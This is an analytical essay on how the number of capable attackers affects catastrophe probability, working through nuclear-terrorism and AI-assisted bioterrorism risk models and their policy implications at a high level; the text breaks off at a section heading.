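# How the number of capable attackers affects the chance that at least one succeeds, and when a tenfold cut in that number helps

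## The formula and what a tenfold cut does to it

When several people, groups or states each have the means to cause a catastrophe, the chance that one happens depends on how many of them there are and how likely each is to cause one. Researchers who study computer security, biological weapons and extraterrestrial civilisations have used this elementary probability, mostly to ask how much danger grows as a technology spreads. It can also be used to work out how much safer the world becomes if fewer actors can carry out an attack, which is more useful for policy.

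A capable actor is a person, group or state with the means to carry out every part of the attack in question, including delivery, whether or not it wants to. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, but Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counted about two people who could end civilisation with such weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

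Let N be the number of capable actors, and p the chance that a given actor both tries and succeeds within a set period, such as a decade. If the actors are independent and alike, the overall attack probability, meaning the chance that at least one attack succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. It rises almost in proportion to N at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. A simple way to find where a given danger lies on this curve is to make a tenfold cut in N, keep everything else the same, and compare the probability before and after.

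Nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors obtain a dangerous capability, tries to cut N. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes it for AI that terrorists could misuse. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner) and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute) predict that such controls will grow more intrusive as the capability gets cheaper, and favour putting the effort into society's defences instead. The dispute depends partly on how much risk a smaller N would remove. A tenfold cut could remove anything from nine tenths of the risk to practically none.

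### Deriving the formula

The overall attack probability, meaning the chance that at least one attack succeeds, is easiest to calculate from the chance that none does. A single actor causes no catastrophe, either because it fails or because it never tries, with probability 1 − p. For two independent actors, the chance that neither causes one is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for N actors it is (1 − p)^N. The overall attack probability is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

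Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, goes through the same steps for a computer network that many attackers try to enter. There, p is the chance that every layer of defence fails against a given attacker, but the last step is the same. The formula also applies when no one is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive it for well-meaning agents, any one of whom might mistake a harmful project for a beneficial one and go ahead with it alone.

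Multiplying N by p gives the expected successes, which is the average number of successful attacks if none of them stopped the others. This number can exceed 1, so it can't be read as the overall attack probability, the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Twenty actors with a 10% chance each have two expected successes and an overall attack probability of 88%.

The two quantities are closely linked all the same. Any power can be written with the exponential function, so (1 − p)^N equals e^(N × ln(1 − p)). For small p, the logarithm ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p; the next term in the series is −p²/2, which is tiny when p is. Therefore

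overall attack probability ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

N and p now affect the probability only through their product. A hundred actors with a 1% chance each and ten thousand actors with a 0.01% chance each both have one expected success, and their chances of at least one success are 63.4% and 63.2%. Lohn observes that a military network may face a few highly skilled attackers, while a company with valuable data may face many mediocre ones. The odds of a breach are nearly the same for both if the expected number of successes is the same and no single attacker's chance is large.

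The approximation is slightly low, and the gap widens as p grows. With ten actors who each have a 10% chance of success, the exact probability that at least one succeeds is 65%, and the approximation gives 63%. With two actors at 50% each, the figures are 75% and 63%, so the exact formula is the better choice there.

When expected successes are few, 1 − e^(−Np) is almost the same as Np, so risk is roughly proportional to the number of actors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) assumes that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to make one, so that orders of magnitude more capable people would mean orders of magnitude more risk. This is approximately true only when the starting probability is low. Ten times as many people would raise a probability of 0.5% almost tenfold, to 4.9%, but would raise a probability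 of 20% to 89%, an increase by a factor of about four and a half.

At the other end the curve is flat, because the overall attack probability is so close to its ceiling that changing N hardly moves it. This state is called saturation. The documentation of Aggregate, a software package for modelling insurance losses, gives an example with an average of twelve events a year, where the chance of a year without any is 6.1 in a million. Doubling the rate would not noticeably change the chance of at least one event.

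### The cut at different starting points

The expected number of successes determines the result, so each row in a table of tenfold cuts needs only that number. The figures below use the exponential approximation.

| Expected successes before the cut | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 | 90% |
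| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 54 | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 69 | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 63% | 37 | 37% |
| 30 | about 100% | 95% | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | about 100% | about 100% | no visible change | no visible change |

The middle rows are surprising because the cut helps a lot even when a successful attack is very likely without it. At three expected successes, the cut lowers the probability of at least one successful attack from 95% to about 25%. At ten, it raises the chance that no attack succeeds from one in 22,000 to better than one in three. The cut becomes nearly useless only as the expected number of successes approaches thirty.

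If each capable person has a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack within the period, the chance of at least one attack is 9.6% with 10 such people, 63% with 100, and 99.996% with 1,000. With 10,000, the chance of no attack is less than 1 in 10^40.

Cutting the number of capable attackers from 10,000 to 1,000 takes the capability away from 9,000 people but barely changes the probability that at least one succeeds. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 removes only 900 people and lowers the probability by 37 percentage points. Going from 100 to 10 lowers it by another 54. Removing the 90 people in that last step reduces the risk far more than removing the first 9,000, although each of the 9,000 was just as dangerous. The first cut is still necessary because the later ones could not work without it, but a government that stops at 1,000 gains almost no safety.

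### Where the cut removes the most probability

The fall in percentage points is small at both ends of the table and large in the middle, so there must be a peak. Write x for the expected successes before the cut. The probability is 1 − e^(−x) before and 1 − e^(−x/10) after, and the difference between the two is

e^(−x/10) − e^(−x).

The peak lies where the derivative of this expression is zero, that is, where e^(−x) equals one tenth of e^(−x/10). Dividing one side by the other leaves e^(−0.9x) = 1/10, and taking logarithms gives x = ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6. At that point the overall attack probability falls from 92% to 23%, a drop of 70 points. No other starting point does better. (For a cut by some other factor k, the peak is at ln(k)/(1 − 1/k). Halving N does the most good at about 1.4 expected successes, where the probability goes from 75% to 50%.)

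So a probability above 90% is not yet a reason to dismiss the cut. It is close to where the cut works best.

A tenfold cut in the number of attackers changes the chance that nobody succeeds from (1 − p)^N to (1 − p)^(N/10), which is the tenth root of the original chance. The new probability that at least one attacker succeeds can therefore be calculated exactly from the old one, without knowing N or p. If that probability is 90% before the cut, the chance that nobody succeeds is 10%. The tenth root of 0.1 is 0.79, so the probability of a successful attack falls to 21%. The same cut lowers a probability of 99% to 37%, 99.9% to 50%, and 99.9999% to 75%. For the probability to still be 90% after the cut, the original chance that nobody succeeds must be about one in ten billion.

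In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project is mildly harmful, and each agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is roughly 50%. With forty, on the same assumptions, it is 99.9%. A tenfold cut from forty agents to four would therefore turn an outcome that an observer might well call inevitable into one that is about as likely as not.

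Calling an attacker's success "almost certain" is too imprecise for deciding whether to cut N. The phrase covers both 99.9% and 99.99999999%, which no one can tell apart by observation, but a tenfold cut in N lowers the first probability much more than the second.

The last two columns of the table also follow different patterns, and arguments about nonproliferation can go wrong by confusing them. The relative fall, meaning the share of the original risk that the cut removes, approaches 90% when expected successes are few and declines steadily as they increase. The absolute fall, in percentage points, peaks near 2.6 expected successes. A policy reported to "eliminate 90% of the risk" may lower it only from 1% to 0.1%.

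For a decision about costs, the absolute fall in risk is normally the right measure. Take an attack that would kill a million people and could happen only once. If the expected number of successes starts at 0.01, a tenfold cut removes 90% of the risk and averts about 9,000 expected deaths. If it starts at thirty, the same cut removes only 5% of the risk but averts about 50,000 expected deaths. If the cut costs the same in both cases, it is therefore worth more than five times as much in the second. The costs will often differ, though, because thirty expected successes may well mean a far larger population to control.

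### Harm that happens once and harm that adds up

That example depended on the attack happening only once. Harm is one-time if the first success causes all of it and later successes add nothing. The end of civilisation is the clearest example, so Sotos stops the model at the first trigger. If the damage is H, the expected harm is H × [1 − (1 − p)^N]. Lohn uses the same expression for a network breach, multiplying the impact of the breach by the likelihood that at least one attacker gets in. Expected harm is therefore proportional to the chance of at least one success, and where that curve is flat, changing N barely changes the expected harm.

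Harm is additive when each further success adds a similar amount, as with ordinary bombings and most thefts and frauds. If each success does damage h, the expected harm is N × p × h, which rises in proportion to N without limit. A tenfold cut in N therefore removes 90% of the expected harm, whatever the starting number. If thirty successes are expected, the cut reduces that number to three, but the probability of at least one success falls only from about 100% to 95%. Judging the cut by that probability would miss nearly all of its benefit.

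The additive form is common in risk analysis. For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the rate of attempts by the success rate and by the severity of an attack. They use the product to judge which way each factor is moving, without assigning numbers, and it works well for that. If the factors were given numbers, whether the product was suitable would depend on the kind of harm. For an attack that could destroy a society, thirty expected successes would not mean thirty destroyed societies, so the product would overstate both the harm and the benefit of cutting N. The distinction hardly matters when expected successes are far below one, because the chance of at least one success is then nearly equal to the expected number.

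In many real cases, the benefit of a tenfold cut lies between these two results. For example, a second epidemic released in the same year would kill many people who had survived the first, but borders would already be closed and people would already be staying at home.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The derivation assumes that the actors are independent, that they all have the same p, that the period is fixed, and that p stays the same when N changes.

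Independence fails most obviously in cyberattacks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that mass attacks on a given target, such as those by worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), typically all fail or all succeed, because every copy tries the same trick. Suppose the trick has a 10% chance of beating the target's defences. Then a thousand copies together have a 10% chance, and so do a hundred, whereas the formula would give more than 99.99% for both. The tenfold cut achieves nothing, even though the probability is far from saturated. Lohn worries that AI could make the attempts original enough to be independent, in which case their number would affect the probability as the formula predicts.

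Human attackers fall somewhere in the middle. Hackers form tight communities, as Lohn noted in the earlier work, and people who learn the same methods tend to fail against the same defences. This makes the chance that at least one succeeds lower than the formula gives. Uncertainty about a p that all actors share lowers the estimate in a similar way. The expected number of successes is still N times p however similar the actors are, so if the harm from each success adds to the total, expected harm stays proportional to N.

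Attackers never all have the same p. For a given average, Sotos remarks, variation raises the probability that at least one succeeds. If ten actors each have a 10% chance, the overall probability is 65%, but if one is certain to succeed and the other nine are harmless, it is 100% with the same average. When every individual chance is small, this variation hardly matters, and one can use the sum of the individual chances in place of Np.

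Variation between actors matters much more when N is cut, because the effect depends on who is removed. Suppose there are a hundred capable actors. Ten are determined and have a 10% chance of success each, while the other ninety are nearly harmless, with a 0.1% chance each. The overall attack probability is 68%. A policy that stops the ninety and misses the ten cuts N tenfold but lowers the probability only to 65%. Stopping ninety actors at random would lower it to about 10% on average. Using a tenfold cut as a test assumes that the actors who remain are like those removed. Real controls may well do worse than this, since determined actors are more likely to make the effort to get around them.

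In Sotos's version, p is a chance per year, and the exponent is the number of actors multiplied by the number of years. Having a tenth of the actors over ten times as many years therefore gives the same probability, so a figure for the benefit of a cut means little without the period it covers.

The formula also assumes that p does not depend on N, but for well-meaning agents it arguably should. Bostrom and colleagues show that an agent who knows others could also act should demand stronger evidence before acting. In their worked example, with values and errors measured in standard deviations, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If everyone followed that advice, each agent's p would shrink as N grew, and the probability of a mistake would rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

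Terrorists have no such reason to hold back, but p can change for them too. Police can watch ten suspects more closely than a hundred, which would lower p and make a cut more effective than the table implies. But violent groups may compete to recruit the few people who still have a rare skill, which would raise p as N falls.

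## Nuclear terrorism with two capable groups

The number of groups capable of nuclear terrorism, N, may be as low as one or two. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates, from one plausible set of inputs, a 29% chance that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. The number of groups is one of those inputs, so the effect of a tenfold cut is easy to calculate.

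Bunn's N counts only groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), US intelligence concluded in 1986 that a few terrorist groups could make a nuclear bomb but were unlikely to try. Under Bunn's definition, N for that year would be at or near zero. Leaving out groups that would never try lowers N but raises the average chance of success per group by the same factor, so the expected number of successes stays the same.

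### How the model works

Each year, each group has some chance of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make one. For simplicity, the model limits each group to at most one attempt a year, so the expected number of attempts per year is the sum of these chances.

A group can try to get nuclear material in four ways: break into a facility or attack a shipment, get an insider to steal it, buy stolen material on the black market, or persuade a state to hand some over. Bunn separates these routes because different policies would block them. A group that gets the material must still build a working bomb, deliver it, and detonate it.

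The chance s that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is therefore the chance of getting the material, times the chance of building a bomb from it, times the chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance of getting the material is the sum, over the four routes, of the chance that the group chooses a route times the chance that the route works.

The last step is the basic formula. Each attempt can have its own s, but if they all have the same s and there are A attempts a year, the yearly probability of at least one attack is

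1 − (1 − s)^A.

The exponent counts attempts here, and the number of groups affects the result by changing how many attempts there are.

### The numerical example

Bunn assumes two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. He makes the following assumptions about the four routes.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
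|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%. (The printed sum has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the state route, but the result is correct.) A group that has the material has a 40% chance of building a bomb and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6% chance of ending in an explosion. The yearly probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year probability is 1 − 0.966^10, or 29%.

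The figure of 0.6 attempts per year is an average, and using it as an exponent is a shortcut. A stricter calculation gives each group a 0.3 × 5.6% = 1.68% chance of causing an attack in any one year. The chance that neither of the two groups causes an attack in ten years is then 0.9832^20, so the probability of at least one attack is 28.7%, close to the shortcut's result. With either method, each group has about a 16% chance of causing an attack within the decade, so in this example N = 2 and p = 16%.

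Theft by insiders accounts for nearly half of the risk, and deliberate transfer by states for only a twentieth. Bunn thinks such a transfer very unlikely, because the state would lose control of its most powerful weapon and could expect overwhelming retaliation if anyone traced the bomb to it. President George W. Bush had called rogue states the most likely source of such weapons for terrorists, and this belief was central to the case for invading Iraq. On these figures, blocking the state route completely would lower the ten-year probability only from 29% to 28%, provided that groups who would have tried it gave up. If they switched to the other three routes in the same proportions as before, the probability would rise to 34%, because they would no longer waste attempts on governments that almost always refuse.

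That odd result comes from treating the terrorists' choices as fixed numbers. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) object that a model should predict such choices instead of taking them as inputs. They also doubt that any numerical probability of nuclear terrorism is meaningful.

### Evidence for the number of groups and attempts

Bunn put the number of groups in 2006 at one or two, counting al-Qaeda and possibly some Chechen terrorists. There were arguably none before the late 1980s, when al-Qaeda began to take shape, along with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and sought nuclear weapons.

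The number of groups depends partly on what counts as a group. Al-Qaeda could count as a single organisation, or as a central one plus several of the more capable groups it inspired. Counting these groups separately raises N but hardly changes the total risk, because the smaller groups have very little chance of success.

Most terrorists don't count as capable attackers because they prefer weapons they know will work. A bomb project could also take months or years, and the National Academies note that each message or meeting between leaders and operatives gives the authorities another chance to find them. Even the Islamic State, which made and used its own chemical weapons, left little public evidence of a focused nuclear effort.

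The number of groups may still be one or two, though their chances of success may have improved. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) argues that al-Qaeda still wants weapons of mass destruction and has regained safe havens, while American intelligence has lost some of its reach. *Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) did not foresee an imminent attack. Both could be right, because in the 2006 example the chance of an attack in any given year is only 3.4% even with two determined groups.

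The rate of attempts is slightly better supported. Bunn counts three to six known attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material in the preceding fifteen years. If two groups existed for most of that time, each made an attempt in about 10% to 20% of years. The example uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10%, the ten-year probability of an attack would be 11%, and with 20% it would be 21%.

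### Tenfold cuts from 200 groups to a fraction of one

Suppose that the number of groups changes and all the other values stay as they are in the example.

| Groups | Expected attempts in ten years | Expected successes | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 34 | about 100% |
| 20 | 60 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 0.2 on average | 0.6 | 0.034 | 3.4% |

Going from 200 groups to 20 lowers the probability by only three percentage points. Going from 20 to 2 lowers it by 68 points, which is close to the largest drop any tenfold cut can produce. The final cut removes another 26 points, which is 88% of the risk that was left.

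The figure of 0.2 groups is an average over time or over possible futures. It could mean that one group is active for two of the ten years, which gives exactly the 3.4% in the table. It could also mean a 20% chance that one group is active for the whole decade and an 80% chance that none is. The probability of an attack is then 20% of 16%, or 3.2%. The two results are close because the probabilities of an attack are small.

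A government facing two groups can eliminate one, which lowers the ten-year probability to 16%, or both, which lowers it to zero until a new one forms. It can't cut their number tenfold the way it might cut a population of thousands. An average of 0.2 groups would require breaking up such groups soon after they form or discouraging most of them from forming.

The 3.4% is also the yearly probability with two groups, since a tenth of the groups over ten years make as many attempts as all of them in one year. Whatever the yearly probability is, it becomes the ten-year probability after a tenfold cut in the number of groups. Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) contrasts Bunn's estimate with that of the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20% a year. That compounds to 89% over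 ten years, which a tenfold cut would reduce to 20%. With Bunn's other values, about thirteen groups would be needed to produce a risk as high as Garwin's. The cut would lower the ten-year probability by 69 percentage points under Garwin's estimate and 26 under Bunn's, even though someone who accepts Garwin's might call an attack practically inevitable.

Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, which covers the destruction and part of the worldwide economic damage that would follow. The expected loss over a decade is $1.17 trillion with two groups and about $140 billion with an average of 0.2 groups, so the cut would be worth roughly $100 billion a year. If the ten-year probability of an attack were only 1%, as some analysts believed, the same cut would be worth less than $4 billion a year.

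These figures count the harm only once, however many attacks succeed. This hardly matters with two groups, because a second attack is unlikely, but it matters a great deal with 200. The expected number of successful attacks in the model is then 34 in a decade, and a cut to 20 groups would reduce it to about three. Governments would surely respond to the first explosions, so there would probably never be 34. Even so, the cut could save many cities, although it lowers the probability of at least one attack by just three points.

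### Fewer groups or less successful ones

Bunn notes that the model's outcome is somewhat less sensitive to the number of groups and attempts than to the other main parameters. The chance that an attempt succeeds is proportional to the chances of getting the material, building the bomb and delivering it, so halving any one of these halves the chance of success. The number of groups instead appears in the model's exponent.

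The remark is correct, but the difference is tiny when success rates are as low as in the example. Halving the number of groups lowers the ten-year probability from 29.2% to 15.9%, while halving the success rate lowers it to 15.7%. Tenfold cuts lower it to 3.4% and 3.3%, respectively.

The gap between halving the number of attempts and halving their success rate widens when each attempt has a good chance of success. Attempts at nuclear terrorism have a far lower chance. For example, six attempts with a 50% chance each have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Halving the number of attempts lowers this to 88%, while halving the success rate lowers it to 82%.

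Lowering the success rate can also leave the chance of an attack almost unchanged. With 200 groups, making every attempt ten times less likely to succeed would still leave a 97% chance of an attack, the same as cutting the number of groups to 20. The note therefore gives no real reason to prefer one kind of policy to the other, and cost and feasibility matter much more to that choice.

### Why the model counts groups and not sites

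Bunn argues that a few terrorist groups will make only a few attempts at theft, however many facilities hold bomb material, and therefore considers two kinds of earlier models unrealistic. Some gave each facility a fixed chance of theft, so that twice as many facilities meant twice the risk, even though building more facilities would not create more terrorist groups. Others made the risk proportional to the quantity of material, but a site with enough for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since thieves need only enough for one.

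The number of sites, by contrast, affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Terrorists are likely to pick the sites with the weakest security, where they are also more likely to succeed. In 2006, some research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. No binding global rules existed, so security varied widely between countries. Each additional site makes it more likely that at least one has security weak enough for a group to rob it.

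A tenfold cut in the number of sites could therefore remove most of the risk of theft or very little of it. If a government closed nine tenths of its sites but kept the one with the chain-link fence, a group that knew about that site would have nearly the same chance of success as before. Removing the material from a few of the worst-guarded sites might reduce the risk far more. With fewer sites, a country can also afford to guard each one better.

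### What counterterrorism and better security would achieve

Bunn uses the model to compare policies. In one example, counterterrorism eliminates 20% of the groups and makes the remaining ones 40% less likely to succeed. An average of 1.6 groups remain, together making 0.48 attempts a year. According to the article, the ten-year probability of nuclear terrorism falls from 29% to 9.4%.

The printed calculation mistakenly applies the 40% reduction to 0.034, the yearly probability of an attack, instead of 0.056, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The correct product, 0.056 × 0.6, is also 0.034, so the calculation may have applied the reduction twice by accident. With the right number, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^0.48, or 1.6%, and the ten-year probability is about 15%. The policy cuts the risk roughly in half, about as much as eliminating one of the two groups would.

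Most of that benefit comes from weakening the groups that remain. Eliminating 20% of the groups and doing nothing else would lower the ten-year probability only to 24%, while making all of them 40% less likely to succeed would lower it to 19%. This supports Bunn's point that counting only the groups such policies eliminate understates the policies' value. Addressing the causes of terrorism might have left Osama bin Laden still seeking a bomb, but with more trouble finding money and recruits.

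With the correction, counterterrorism and guarding the material reduce the risk by about the same amount on these assumptions. In another example, security upgrades halve the success rate of theft by outsiders and insiders, and reduce that of black-market purchases by 40%. Groups see that their prospects are worse and make 20% fewer attempts. The ten-year probability falls to 14%, which is calculated correctly. Counterterrorism looks clearly better in print because its published figure, 9.4%, is too low.

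The assumptions are illustrative, and terrorists might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons instead of making fewer attempts. Bunn recommends pursuing both policies together, and the correction doesn't weaken that advice. If the two policies' effects multiplied, the ten-year probability would fall to about 7%, still twice what it would be after a tenfold cut in the number of groups.

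## Engineered epidemics: a million capable people, few attempts

In Bunn's example of nuclear terrorism, only two groups are capable of an attack. Far more people may be capable of engineering an epidemic, but hardly any of them would try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, and that future AI systems could raise this number to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.05%.

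On these estimates, a million people with such a capability would be expected to produce about 0.11 successes in ten years, fewer than the 0.34 expected from Bunn's two groups. Even with a million capable people, the risk is far from saturation, where cutting N no longer helps.

### The six parameters

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, considers only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six numbers:

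- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as the police
- the chance that such a person seriously tries in a given year, which means at least a month of effort
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the average number of deaths if it does

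The first three give N, the number of capable people. The fourth and fifth give p, here a chance per year, and the sixth gives the harm.

The inputs differ for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. In the AI scenario, AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and companies have not yet added safeguards.

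| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would overcome other obstacles | Serious attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, with AI 40% | 67% | 0.3, with AI 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, with AI 11% | 26% | 0.03, with AI 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, with AI 1% | 26% | 0.01, with AI 0.02 |

For all three groups, a release has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

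The evidence behind these inputs is uneven. Education statistics give a fairly good count of the people, and past pandemics give a fair idea of the deaths. For the laboratory success rates, Righetti relied on interviews, earlier expert estimates and a survey, and the experts disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

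Success rates depend heavily on persistence. From past plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about a third would go on for three months and only 8% for a year. Most novices who could succeed today are among the few who would keep going. AI would have to speed up the work a lot to make many more novices capable, because most would give up within a few months.

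The published results are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which draws the inputs from wide ranges, so the rounded inputs in the table do not multiply out to them. They give 124,000 capable people today and 1.13 million with AI, and yearly chances of 0.16% and 1.14%. The gap is larger for deaths. A 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would mean about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but the published median is 14,000. (Averages over the same simulations would be higher than the medians, because a few runs give very large risks.)

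### Why eleven times the people bring seven times the risk

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the people whom AI adds belong to groups that are less likely to try. If the new people were like the old ones and nothing else changed, the risk would rise nearly elevenfold at such low probabilities. The breakdown below uses rounded inputs.

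| Group | Capable today | Capable with AI | Share of risk today | Share of risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 74% | 21% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 6% | 18% |

Biology PhDs are a sixth of the capable people today but account for three quarters of the risk. Righetti assumes they attempt attacks at ten times the rate of STEM graduates, reasoning that they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. AI makes about a million more people capable, 98% of whom have no biology PhD.

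Righetti assumes that AI also doubles the attempt rates of the two less trained groups, so the comparison changes more than N. People are more likely to try something if they expect it to work. Without that doubling, the rounded inputs would give nine times as many capable people but only about four times the risk.

This assumption is hard to test, but it matters for policy. If capability and willingness rise together, a policy that keeps novices incapable also discourages them from trying, so it reduces the risk more than the fall in N alone would suggest.

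### A tenfold cut over ten years

This test cuts the number of capable people from 981,000 to 98,100, keeping the same mix of groups and attempt rates. As in the nuclear example, the chance for one year becomes the chance for ten years. The results below use Righetti's central estimate and the two ends of his 90% range.

| Estimate with AI | Yearly chance | Chance in ten years | After a tenfold cut |
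|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.15% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Central | 1.05% | 10% | 1.05% |
| Upper bound | 12.75% | 74% | 13% |

The tenfold cut removes about 90% of the risk at the central estimate and still removes 83% at the upper bound. The risk falls by nine percentage points at the central estimate and by 62 at the upper bound, not far from the maximum of 70 for any tenfold cut. As with Garwin's high estimate for nuclear terrorism, the higher estimate gives the stronger reason for the cut.

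Removing the AI assistance would have a similar effect to the tenfold cut, returning the yearly chance to 0.15% and the ten-year chance to 1.5%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a large number of malicious people may exist, and that if they all have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the warning alongside the doubts of several biosecurity researchers. Amodei's statement is true of any attempt rate above zero, given enough time. At the central estimate, the chance of an epidemic reaches 50% after 66 years. With a tenth as many capable people, reaching 50% would take about 660 years, long enough for vaccines and other defences to change completely.

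### How many attempts would make the cut useless

Even with a million capable people, the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic stays far below 100% because so few of them try. The published medians imply about 0.05 attacks a year per million capable people, or one every 19 years. Only one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so each capable person has roughly a 1 in 93 million chance of causing one in a given year.

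The next table raises the attempt rate and leaves everything else in the AI scenario as it is.

| Attempts per million capable people a year | Expected epidemics in ten years | Chance of at least one | After a tenfold cut in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 65% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 92% | 22% |
| 5 | 11 | 99.997% | 65% |
| 15 | 30 | about 100% | 95% |

The cut lowers the risk by the most percentage points when attempts are about 24 times as common as in the central estimate. It becomes nearly useless only when they are about 280 times as common, at 15 per million people a year. That is roughly a quarter of the US homicide rate and about 180 times the US mass-shooting rate that Righetti uses for comparison. At the upper bound of 12.75% a year, attempts would still have to become 22 times as common.

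More capable people could not produce saturation by themselves either. If AI made all 220 million people in the model capable, and they tried as often as in the AI scenario, the expected number of epidemics in a decade would be about ten. A tenfold cut in the number of capable people would still lower the chance of at least one epidemic from nearly 100% to 65%.

So a million capable people could push the chance of at least one success close to 100% only if a much larger share of them wanted to cause an epidemic. This makes the attempt rate the most important number in the argument, and it is also among the least certain.

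### Evidence for a low attempt rate

One database lists only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti judges that about two attempts in thirty years might have aimed at an epidemic if that had been feasible. No terrorist has successfully used a contagious pathogen.

Terrorists' usual motives also suggest a low rate of attempts. Most want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination brings it with far less work. A contagious disease could kill the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

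Being able to carry out a biological attack does not seem to make people want to. The magazine Transformer notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use such a weapon. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He said most people don't want to commit it and are busy.

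This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people have had the capability. Suppose 20,000 biologists had had it for the past twenty years. Even at seven attempts per million people a year, over twenty times the rate in the model, the chance of seeing no attack would have been 6%. The absence of attacks therefore rules out very high rates among biologists, but it is consistent with 0.03, 0.3 or 3 attempts per million a year.

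The model's rate for STEM graduates may be too high. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate American presidents. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but an appendix uses the same 32 plots to calculate one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, since 175 million adults over nearly eighty years make about 14 billion person-years. It also derives one attempt per 450 million person-years from past biological plots, and its overall estimate is one in a billion per person per year. All three of the appendix's figures are less than a tenth of the model's 0.03 per million. Righetti suspects that many plots never enter the public record, which could justify part of the difference.

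A correction to the attempt rates would change whom a policy should target. At the model's rates, taking the capability away from everyone except the PhDs would lower the yearly chance from 1.14% to 0.24%. If the two less trained groups had a tenth of those attempt rates, the chance with AI would be only 0.33%. The same policy would then lower it to 0.24%, removing 96% of the capable people but only about a quarter of the risk. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices.

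### Evidence for a higher one

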